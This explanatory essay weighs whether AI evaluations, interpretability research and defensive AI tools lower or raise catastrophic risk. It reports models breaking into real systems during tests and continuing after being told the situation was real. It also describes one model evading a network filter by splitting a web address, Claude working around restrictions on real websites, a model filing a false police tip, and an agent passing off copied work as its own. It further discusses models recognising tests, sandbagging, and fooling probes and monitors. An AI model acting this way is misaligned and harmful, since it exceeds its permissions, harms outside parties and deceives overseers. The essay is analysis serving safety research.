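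OpenAI added safeguards in 2026 after concluding that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored everything it did with tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI also paused internal work that didn't comply with the new rules. But it had already begun tightening its controls after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, so it might have added some of these safeguards even without the finding.

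A before-and-after comparison in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives clearer evidence. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gained access to OpenAI's next flagship model on 26 October. Four days later it reported that an early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the model then refused every such request. It went on sale on 17 November.

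The test clearly changed the model but may have had little effect on the risk. Every version with the full set of safeguards had refused these requests from the start, so the repair matters only if someone gets past the other safeguards. In its own tests, OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become less resistant to jailbreaks. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the company adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses, but that this only partly solved the problem.

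In all these cases the developer added safeguards and released the model. But a test might one day reveal a danger that no available safeguard can contain, and then the risk falls only if somebody stops work. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the early days of such testing, noted that it was unclear what developers should do after such a finding. It suggested that whenever one leading developer discovers a sufficiently dangerous ability, all leading developers should pause certain work until they have analysed the ability and taken adequate precautions.

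Developers have since moved away from promising this. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November, when it organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The decision doesn't prove that Anthropic would ignore an alarming result, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But it does mean that a very bad result leads to a halt less reliably than a moderately bad result leads to a new filter.

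Many governments and companies have built their plans on if-then commitments, under which a developer promises certain precautions if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Such plans work only if the tests are accurate, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, judged that capability tests were not on track to fill this role.

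### Good results that mean little

A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness and usually detect it in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for reasoning about grading or oversight that is outside the model's assigned task. Metagaming is not harmful in itself, but a model needs it to get around safety training, and it may continue after it stops appearing in the chain of thought.

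Newer models show more awareness of being tested. GPT-6 Astra mentioned the possibility of a test far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of awareness. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the outside tester Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. The true share may be higher, because this model writes down less of what affects its answers. Transformer reports that Apollo concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned.

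By Bayes' rule, passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is aligned if a misaligned model can recognise the test. Suppose that before a test, a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned model passes 99 percent of the time. If a misaligned model can't recognise the test, it passes 20 percent of the time, so a pass raises the probability of alignment to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.20), or 83 percent. If it always recognises the test and then behaves like an aligned model, a pass leaves the probability at 50 percent. If it recognises the test half the time, it passes about 60 percent of the time, and a pass raises the probability to 62 percent. More tests of the same kind won't help much if the model recognises all of them by the same clues.

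A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines good results more than bad ones, because misbehavior is informative even if the model suspects a test. Tests of ability have a similar weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly and seem less dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI instructed it to, but that doesn't show that it would do so without being told to. Test scores can also be misleadingly alarming, as when forecasters took a high score on the virology test to mean that AI would help beginners in the laboratory.

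The testing group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version. In October 2026 it published a review of a broader claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right. But its main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and it gave less weight to their training and to Anthropic's safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

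The review also shows how a public report can reassure people more than it should. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. And if risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, the conclusion that it is low becomes less secure with each stronger model, even if alignment test scores stay the same. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most such tests, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that developers are falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow.

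A test can give the wrong direction for a safeguard's effect. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) simulated AI agents buying and selling hotel stays under two rules, one that kept sellers from asking about a buyer's budget and another that kept them from forcing extras into the basic price. In the first version, which used a model with 3 billion parameters, the rules raised the combined gains of buyers and sellers by 35 units. But sellers under the rules had also used a different offer format, which let buyers pick the best combination of extras. When every seller used the same format, the rules lowered the combined gains by 13.9 units, with an interval from −26.2 to −5.2. The effects differed between model sizes, and Zhu and Chang do not conclude that such rules fail. The study did not examine catastrophic risk, but a developer who tests a new safeguard together with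 some other change could make the same mistake.

False assurance raises the risk only if somebody believes a result and takes fewer precautions because of it. There is little direct evidence that this has happened. OpenAI disclosed the awareness findings itself, and within a week of publishing the GPT-6 Astra card it added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. But OpenAI's product announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and customers are more likely to read the announcement than the warning. Nobody outside OpenAI can know whether the company would have been more careful without the good alignment scores.

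### Scores that become targets

Developers compete on test scores, so tests of ability can also encourage them to build more powerful models. Safety tests can have the same effect if more powerful models tend to score better on them.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety tests track the general ability of language models. They combined dozens of models' scores on common tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of ability, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. It captured about three-quarters of that variation. The correlation with this measure was roughly 0.8 for tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics, so a developer could improve its scores on these safety tests just by training a larger model. Other safety tests, including some of bias and of resistance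 to adaptive attacks, were much less closely related to ability. The correlation was strongly negative for a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, which is scored so that less knowledge counts as safer.

The models in that study are long out of date. Recent results suggest that at least some newer tests measure something other than capability. GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than GPT-6 Astra in several respects, yet it did no better on most alignment tests, was at first less resistant to jailbreaks, and was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. However, this compares only two models from one company and does not repeat the 2024 analysis.

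Tests of dangerous abilities can be targets more directly. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, alongside the model's scores in mathematics and abstract reasoning. A high score is both a warning about misuse and a selling point to security professionals. The test may not have made OpenAI pursue the ability, because the company already had good commercial reasons to build a model that excels at programming, and such a model would probably be good at finding flaws anyway.

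A test score also becomes less informative once developers have trained against the test or its answers have leaked into the training data. OpenAI worried that this had happened with ExploitBench, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so leaked answers alone did not explain its perfect score on ExploitBench. During the test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was disclosing to the software's maintainers.

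The problem is harder to rule out for tests of good behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent. This could mean that Astra respects limits much better, that it has learned to recognise this kind of test, or some of both. In its revised system card, OpenAI clarified how the test relates to Astra's training and which tests it built after training ended. These later tests are harder to train against, but a model can still recognise them.

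### The case for publishing anyway

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that sharing information about what AI models can and can't do reduces risk on balance, even if it attracts more investment to AI. He meant test results, the test tasks, and discussions of what AI agents do well or badly, including small improvements in the agents' design that are hard to separate from the results. He wrote at the request of a testing group he had helped start, so he was not a neutral judge, though he said he had supported the group because he already held these views.

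Christiano's main reason is that underestimating AI is dangerous. A developer that doesn't realise how capable its model is will spend too little on protecting it from theft, and may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond largely to what AI can visibly do. Christiano thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. He expected the acceleration of AI progress to have a smaller effect, because the people who push AI forward fastest already know what their models can do, while outsiders depend on published results. Progress also depends on chips, money and trained engineers, and test results do little to increase the supply of these. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits at 5 to 10 times the harms.

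He also doubted that acceleration in 2023 would be as costly as it seemed. People had invested so little in AI agents that faster progress then would use up easy improvements that somebody would otherwise make later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day in this way would slow it by half a day later on. If a fraction c of the time comes back, and a later day is worth v times as much for safety work as a day now, the net gain in days of present value is

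c × v − 1.

With c = 0.5 and his guess that v is about 2 for technical research, the result is zero. He considered values of c from 0 to 0.9 reasonable. A c of 0.2 would give a loss of 0.6 days and a c of 0.9 a gain of 0.8 days, so his figures don't determine whether this part of the effect is a gain or a loss.

Another part of his argument has held up less well. He thought that agents built from language models were a comparatively safe form of AI because people can follow the steps they work through, so better agents might be good for safety. One critic replied that developers would get better agents by training them end to end on complicated tasks, which would make them hard to inspect. OpenAI now trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that succeed. Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a technique that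 makes its internal traces much harder to read than its predecessor's. The critic still favoured sharing information about capabilities overall, because the argument from better understanding doesn't depend on how developers build agents.

A deeper objection is that nobody has a workable plan for what to do once dangerous abilities appear. Better information won't help if developers will train their models until the warning signs disappear, or carry on regardless. The safeguards added since 2025 show that this objection is too pessimistic about moderate dangers. It is still unclear whether it is right about severe ones, though the retreat from promises to pause supports it.

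Another critic thought the answer depended on what would have happened without the evaluation. If the public is about to get a new kind of agent, testing it first in a controlled setting is useful. But to find out what a model can do, testers sometimes have to build a better agent than anyone else has, and publishing its design could give people that capability months early. Testers can partly avoid this by publishing the score but not the method. Even the score alone might do harm in a decisive race, because rivals who learn that they are level may cut back on safety.

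### Harm during the tests

Some evaluations have themselves done damage. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding between the company and an outside partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access.

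The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that, during tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. An internal research model attacked other organisations' systems. The models were running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its products, because the tests were meant to show what the models could do without those safeguards.

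Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the assigned exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack anything. However, when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 kept attacking, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. So its mistaken belief that it was in a simulation does not fully explain what it did.

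On 9 October, Anthropic described a second group of incidents, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites were run by American government agencies, and in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. *Fortune* reported that police called it unacceptable that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident.

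Anthropic called the impact of these actions minimal, and nothing in either group came close to a catastrophe. But tests of dangerous abilities are an unusual hazard because they combine a developer's strongest model with instructions to attack and no safeguards. A badly isolated test could do more damage as models improve.

The incidents also led to better precautions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that watches for models probing or escaping a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched recent internal tests of unreleased models and found that models had exploited several mistakes in how staff set up the isolation, without compromising any outside system.

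In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removes most of the direct danger, but it could also increase evaluation awareness, because a test is easier to recognise when its websites are fake. Good results would then be less informative.

### The graph and its break-even points

Evaluations affect the risk of catastrophe along at least five paths.

| Path from evaluations to a catastrophe | Signs of the arrows | Sign of the path | What people have measured |
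|---|---|---|---|
| danger found → safeguards → catastrophe | +, +, − | − | Added safeguards in several cases; more refusals in SecureBio's test |
| public knowledge of AI's abilities → stronger policy → catastrophe | +, +, − | − | Nothing beyond guesses such as Christiano's |
| reassuring results → fewer precautions → catastrophe | +, +, + | + | Models' awareness of tests, but not whether anyone took fewer precautions |
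| scores to compete on → faster development → catastrophe | +, +, + | + | Correlations between safety scores and ability, but no effect on speed |
| attacks on real systems → catastrophe | +, + | + | A handful of incidents with little damage |

Nobody has measured the last arrow of any path, and because the signs differ, the graph leaves the total ambiguous. The conflict between the first and third paths is easier to analyse with numbers. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe under strict precautions, 4 percent under ordinary ones and 10 percent under light ones. Without tests, the developer takes ordinary precautions with every model. With tests, it takes strict precautions if a model fails and light ones if it passes. If the tests catch a share s of dangerous models, the risk from a dangerous model is

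s × 1% + (1 − s) × 10%.

The risk is below 4 percent only if s, the share of dangerous models that the tests catch, is more than two-thirds. If the tests catch 80 percent, the risk falls to 2.8 percent, but if they catch half, it rises to 5.5 percent. Evaluation awareness lowers s, so it can make testing raise the risk instead of lowering it, even if the developer's policy stays the same. The break-even point rises if the strictest precautions are less effective, for example because the developer will no longer pause. If they cut the risk only to 3 percent, the tests have to catch more than 86 percent of dangerous models.

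If a pass never leads to lighter precautions, however, the developer takes ordinary precautions with models that pass, and the risk is 4 percent minus three percentage points times s. That is lower than the risk without tests, even if the tests catch very little. This policy is also safer than using good results as evidence that a model needs less protection. Anthropic came close to the safer policy with Claude Opus 4, when it added protections without waiting for proof of danger.

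Evaluations can still raise risk overall if they speed up development. If the tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models and a pass leads to light precautions, faster development would have to multiply the remaining risk by more than 1.43 for this to happen. If a pass changes nothing, it would have to multiply the risk by more than 2.5. Either would be a large effect for published test scores, since companies have many other reasons to hurry.

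Whether tests raise or lower risk also depends on how careful the developer would have been without them. In this example, a developer that would have taken only light precautions can't become less careful after a good result, so tests can only reduce the risk from its models, as long as it acts on bad results. A misleading pass can increase risk more when the developer is careful, because the developer may then drop precautions it would otherwise have taken.

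## Does interpretability research lower or raise catastrophic risk?

Interpretability research might lower risk mainly by helping developers detect deception. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, but its internal computations may still show that it is planning to deceive its developers. They could then retrain or withhold it, even if it had passed every other test. The research might raise risk mainly because engineers who understand a model better can also build a more powerful one. R₀ here is the risk if companies continued developing AI without this research.

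### What interpretability has added to audits

Probes were one of the two main tools Anthropic used to audit Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for one concept, such as dishonesty, in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Anthropic ran probes on every transcript for most of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Claude then filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

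The other tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), has two parts. One turns the activations at a single point in a text into a short written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, and Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes contain made-up claims.

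In one test, Mythos 5 needed data from a web address, but its instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter rejected its first attempt. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. It then split the address into fragments that the filter would not recognise. The NLA's output described this as a trick to get past the filter. A careful reader of the command might have guessed that, so the tool added evidence about what the model internally took itself to be doing. In another case, a probe for boredom happened to flag a transcript in which a coding agent had found the finished solution in its project's history, copied from it, and presented the result as ordinary good engineering.

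Interpretability produced a finding about grading that was harder to get any other way. Anthropic's researchers sampled 50 points from each of many coding transcripts and used the NLA to look for signs that the model was thinking about how it would be graded. Such signs were common in some training tasks and became more common as training went on. The model almost never wrote these thoughts down, and a monitor that read its written reasoning flagged far fewer cases. When the researchers weakened the internal representation of being graded, the model hedged less over minor decisions, drew less attention to its own good conduct, and earned less reward in training. Because they changed the activations themselves, this is evidence of causation, not only correlation. However, the effects were mostly on style, and the version of the model they studied differed somewhat from the one Anthropic released.

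In September, Anthropic did a similar analysis for Claude Mythos 5.1. In some transcripts, the model seemed to believe that it was in a test and had an opportunity to do something unauthorised, and did so anyway. In others, it seemed to have decided on a harmful action before writing out its reasons for and against. Anthropic judged that none of these patterns indicated significant misalignment. But the investigators looked at transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, so their search was poorly suited to finding a misaligned model whose behaviour looks fine.

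In the same system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, not because of anything that probes or NLAs had found. Anthropic does say that it sometimes corrected training problems that its probes had found. So there is better evidence that interpretability has improved training than that it has changed a decision about whether a model is safe to release.

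### Why better tools might also mean stronger models

Correcting a training problem can make a model both safer and more capable. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to search a collection of documents exhaustively. It made a single query, reported that nothing relevant existed, and stopped, although it had 2.43 million tokens (pieces of text) left. According to the NLA, the model was behaving as if its budget were nearly gone. Fixing this would make the model more honest and more useful.

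In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and LawrenceC expected that tools that improve safety would generally also improve capabilities. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the steps of a network's computation. They described three ways this research could speed up AI. It could directly reveal a better design, inspire people who are looking for one, or give engineers faster feedback on whether their changes are working. They knew of no cases of the first and two of the second. But they thought a tool's safety benefit and capability gain were probably proportional, so the lack of capability gains might only mean that the tools weren't yet good enough to do much for either.

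If the two effects really are proportional, the quality of the tools cannot settle the direction. Let u be how much a tool reveals, a the fall in risk per unit of u from better audits, and b the rise in risk per unit from faster progress. The net effect is

R₁ − R₀ = (b − a) × u.

A larger u makes the effect bigger without changing its sign. The dispute is then about a and b, and a record of no harm at a low u gives little information about either.

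Lucius, a researcher whose opinion Hobbhahn and LawrenceC published, set a demanding standard for u. He thought that reliably detecting deception would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that worked about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He saw little sign that current designs were close to the best possible, so he expected such understanding to bring large gains in capabilities too.

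In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares supported interpretability research and thought the field was not yet close to insights that would make AI much more powerful. But he expected that if the field ever succeeded well enough to matter, researchers would come across serious capability improvements before they made AI safe. They would therefore need to start working in private before they found those improvements. He thought it much more urgent to stop publishing research whose whole purpose is to make AI more capable.

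### The Hungry Hungry Hippos case

The best-known example of an interpretability finding that inspired a new design began with Anthropic's work on induction heads. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on information from earlier text. An induction head is a part of this mechanism that finds the last place the current word appeared and predicts the word that followed it there. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, the head predicts "Lovelace".

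Attention requires a lot of computation because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 LessWrong post, explains that this computation grows with n², where n is the length of the text. A state space model instead carries a running summary forward, and in the new design the computation grows with n log n. Going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 would multiply the computation by 10,000 for attention, but by only about 167 for the new design. However, earlier state space models were bad at recalling particular items from far back in a text.

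In December 2022, researchers published H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a state space layer designed to perform associative recall, a task in which a model sees a list of pairs and has to supply the partner of one item. They drew on the induction-heads paper to sketch how a small attention model could solve the task, and built H3 to do the same. The paper introducing Hyena, a follow-up design, also credits interpretability research as an inspiration.

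*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concluded that the two papers would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, though they showed that the worry was more than theoretical. LawrenceC replied that other researchers had previously credited interpretability for advances, but as far as he knew, none of these had contributed to the best models. Designs that help small models often stop helping at larger scale. This did not entirely reassure him, because if very few advances last, each failure is only weak evidence that the next will fail, and a single success could have a very large effect.

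Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, later co-created a simpler successor, a state space design called Mamba. Nvidia and IBM have released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. The companies that build more powerful models than these mostly keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't trace H3's influence any further. An acknowledgement in a paper also doesn't show that the work depended on what it acknowledges. H3's designers might have found the same weakness in state space models by testing them on recall, without knowing how transformers do it.

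### How good is the record?

Whether interpretability has produced few capability gains depends partly on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. Its examples include attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning. Much of that work was informal and mixed with trial and error. If it counts as interpretability, the claim of few gains is wrong, though the claim still seems to hold for more formal research.

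Interpretability can also be defined too broadly. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), which Elliot Mckernon wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis from Justin Shovelain's ideas, cites DeepMind's Chinchilla paper as an example of an interpretability insight that increased capabilities. That paper worked out how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power. DeepMind reached this important finding by training many models and comparing the results, not by studying what happened inside them.

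In 2023, critics of the field argued that interpretability had done as little for safety as for capabilities. One commenter on the H3 post could name only one new alignment method that had come from it, which was steering a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its activations. Anthropic later used a similar technique in its June audit to weaken the model's representation of being graded. It also suppressed the model's representation of being evaluated to check how far its tests could be trusted. Interpretability's known uses in safety work are now more substantial, but the evidence about its effect on capabilities has hardly improved, because companies have little reason to reveal which insights made their models better.

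Researchers could replace some of this guesswork by measuring how much each new technique improves a safety result, such as the detection of hidden backdoors, and how much it improves general ability. A technique that improves the first and leaves the second unchanged has no direct capabilities externality. This is more informative than checking whether safety and capability scores rise together across models, because it tests the technique's own effect. But it would miss indirect effects, such as the influence of induction heads on H3's design. The discovery of induction heads would have passed this test because it made no model more capable when Anthropic published it.

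### Training against the tool

When a tool can detect deception, developers are tempted to train models until it stops detecting any. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC compared publishing such tools to leaking the answers to an exam. A developer could remove only the kinds of deception the tools detect, and the tools would then give false assurance. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC recommended keeping some tests in reserve.

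*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested whether training against a probe stops the probe from working. The researchers trained language models to produce less abusive text, using a probe that detected toxicity in the activations. The probe became less able to detect toxicity after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples, but it kept working after direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. The researchers suggest that training on such comparisons encourages a model to preserve the internal difference between good and bad answers. Using several probes at once helped only slightly.

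When the researchers trained new probes on the altered models, the probes detected toxicity accurately again after either method. The models still contained the information, so a developer could in principle keep monitoring them by retraining its probes. This is easier for toxicity than for deception, because anyone can recognise and label an abusive sentence. To retrain a probe for hidden deception, a developer needs examples of the model deceiving people, and it can't collect these if the old probe was its only way of finding them.

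Anthropic says it never used probe scores as a direct training signal for Mythos 5. This avoids the most obvious danger, but a weaker version remains if staff keep adjusting the training until the probes flag fewer transcripts, because that selects for models the probes don't flag. Some of those models will have lost the bad behaviour, but others may still have it and represent it in a way the probes miss. An audit is more convincing if it includes a tool that nobody consulted during training.

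### Who should see the findings

Hobbhahn and LawrenceC proposed differential publishing, in which researchers first share work that could greatly advance AI capabilities with a few trusted people, and publish low-risk work widely. They considered basic insights into how networks function the riskiest, since these could lead to new designs. Detection methods such as probes seemed less risky to them, and another example of a known mechanism seemed hardly risky at all. A researcher who is unsure can delay publishing, since a publication can't be taken back.

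They also warned against relying on experience, because a few findings will account for most of the effect. If one finding in 50 were seriously harmful to publish, a researcher who published five would see no harm about 90 percent of the time, and would learn very little from that about whether a sixth was safe to publish.

Soares preferred a large community that shared its work freely among members, kept it from everyone else, and committed not to use it to advance capabilities. Such a community would be hard to build around the existing companies. Anthropic does a great deal of interpretability research and also builds some of the most powerful models, so keeping a finding from its rivals would not keep it from Anthropic's own engineers. Commenters on Hobbhahn and LawrenceC's post disagreed about how much this matters. One thought the company's interpretability team must feel pressure to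 help with capabilities, while another expected the team to choose its own research almost freely.

Secrecy would also slow the safety work. A commenter on Soares's post argued that interpretability improves the way cars did, through thousands of small changes by the people who use it, more than through a single great discovery. If so, tools restricted to a few trusted people will stay bad. The researcher Neel Nanda opposed secrecy for similar reasons, and thought that choosing what to study mattered more than choosing what to publish. He argued that if publishing a result would do harm, it would probably have been better to work on something else.

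Far more people work on making AI capable than on understanding it, and both sides cite this in arguing over whether to publish. Supporters of publishing say a new finding helps interpretability research a lot and capabilities research hardly at all, because the interpretability field is so much smaller. Opponents say most of the people who read the finding will use it to build stronger models. Which effect is larger depends on the finding. An insight into how attention works is useful to any engineer, but a better way to tell whether a model believes what it is writing is mainly useful to an auditor. Mckernon and Shovelain similarly consider it safer to study an AI's values than its plans, and safer to build tools for people than tools an AI could use to examine and improve itself.

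The drawback of such targeted research is that it looks only for problems people have already thought of. In the debate over H3, one commenter defended open-ended work as more likely to reveal dangers nobody knew to look for.

### A break-even calculation

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that interpretability research cuts the risk of a catastrophe this century by 0.5 percentage points through better audits. It also brings powerful AI forward by t months, and each of those months adds 0.1 points of risk because society has less time to prepare. Then, in percentage points,

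R₁ − R₀ = −0.5 + 0.1t.

The break-even point is five months. At three months the research lowers the risk by 0.2 points, and at eight it raises the risk by 0.3. If the tools became twice as good and both effects doubled, the three months would become six, and the research would lower the risk by 0.4 points instead of 0.2.

Nobody has measured any of the three inputs. Participants in the debate gave no figure for the benefit of better audits, and developers may offset part of that benefit by moving faster. The commenter who compared interpretability to the car used a value of six months for t, but only in a thought experiment. He preferred a world in which interpretability had brought capabilities forward by six months and anyone could look inside their models fairly easily to a world with neither change.

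A commenter on Hobbhahn and LawrenceC's post roughly guessed that publication norms like the ones they proposed could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10 percent, and so change the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percent. If the extinction figures are percentage points and powerful AI was otherwise five years away, a 10 percent increase in speed would bring it forward by about five and a half months. Each month of acceleration would add 0.02 to 0.18 points of risk. With the same benefit of 0.5 points, the break-even point could be anywhere from under three months to more than two years.

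Some of the acceleration may also be temporary. Christiano guessed in 2023 that slower progress later would cancel half of an early gain in AI agents. If the same were true here, interpretability research would have to bring progress forward by ten months at first to bring powerful AI forward by five.

Some people doubt that the earlier arrival of powerful AI adds risk. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC raise the possibility that capability gains based on understanding are better than gains from making models larger and seeing what works. If engineers learned why transformers behave as they do, they might build models that were more efficient and easier to inspect. A commenter on *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* likewise denied that every slowdown helps, since a slightly more capable model that is better at explaining itself to people could be safer. McAleese also considered the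 possibility that powerful AI would remove other dangers, in which case each month of delay would prolong them. If earlier arrival reduces risk on balance, research that improves audits lowers the total risk however much it speeds up AI.

The optimistic view holds only if systems improved through interpretability research remain understandable. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC expected engineers to soon modify any interpretable design by trial and error until it was hard to understand again. A powerful system made of well-understood parts might also be as opaque as one made of mysterious parts.

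Anthropic worries about speeding up developers with poorer safeguards, so Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, passes requests about building leading language models to a weaker model. The company says it remains uncertain how severe this risk is. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also expected faster progress to add risk. But the survey's scenarios differ in how capable AI is by 2030, not by a stated number of months, so they can't be used to estimate how much risk each month of acceleration adds.

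## Does AI built for defence lower or raise catastrophic risk?

An attacker can use a tool that finds software flaws without modifying it, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first. An interpretability finding, by contrast, adds to the danger only if somebody uses it to build a stronger model. R₀ here is the risk if companies kept building general-purpose AI models but nobody adapted them for defence or gave defenders early access to them.

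Computer security offers the most evidence, because flaws and attacks are common enough to count. Hardly any attack comes close to being a catastrophe, though one that disabled many power grids and water systems at once might. Poor security could also let thieves copy a powerful AI model, or let a misaligned model spread to machines its developers don't control.

### What happens when both sides search harder

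The offence-defence balance is, roughly, how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how it changes when both sides invest more. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are flaws that a program's developers and users don't know about. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, and a flaw that the defender has found is of no use to the attacker. As long as neither A nor D is greater than N, the attacker can expect to hold

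A × (N − D) ÷ N

zero-days. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives the following results.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker holds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attacker and defender have each found only a few flaws, they have seldom found the same ones, so more searching by both mostly increases the number that only the attacker knows about. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, more searching by both reduces that number. If each side starts with 10 flaws and AI improves their searching equally, the tools have to become more than nine times as good before the attacker is worse off than at the start. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in ground invasions, where a half-finished border wall is much less than half as useful as a complete one.

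AI may not help attackers and defenders equally. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares the effects with a ratio R, the harm that a little more offensive AI does divided by the harm that a little more defensive AI prevents. The two amounts are equal when R = 1. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, R is (N − D) ÷ A, where N is the total number of flaws, D is the number defenders find and A is the number attackers find. If there are 100 flaws, R is 9 when each side finds 10, 1 when each finds 50, and about 0.1 when each finds 90. *The Adversarial Discount* adds that attackers can use AI to make defensive AI less effective, which raises R more when defenders rely more heavily on defensive AI.

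Large improvements are easier to assess by comparing totals. Suppose a new tool lets the defender find 50 flaws instead of 10. The attacker, who held 9 zero-days before, will hold more than 9 only if the tool also leaks and lets the attacker find more than 18 flaws. If it leaks completely, the attacker finds 50 and holds 25. But if attackers were going to find 50 flaws anyway, using general-purpose models, they would have held 45 zero-days without the defender's tool and hold 25 with it. Attackers end up with 25 in both cases, so an analyst can tell whether the tool did harm or good only by estimating how many they would have held without it.

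Eric Rescorla, a computer security specialist, argued in 2005 that defenders gain little by searching for flaws, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the most sophisticated study of the question, published by RAND in 2017, supported his view without settling the matter. In their own model, he is right when defenders search only a little. However, two automated tools may find the same flaws more often than two people would, and this overlap favours the defender. If each side finds 10 flaws, the attacker is left with 9 zero-days when one flaw is shared, but only 5 when five are. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, but expect it to favour defence in the long run, provided that defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than developers add new ones.

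### The time between discovery and repair

In that model a flaw becomes harmless the moment a defender finds it. In practice somebody has to write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine, and an attacker may find the flaw in the meantime. If attackers find it at an average rate λ and the repair takes time T, the chance that they find it before the repair is

1 − e^(−λT).

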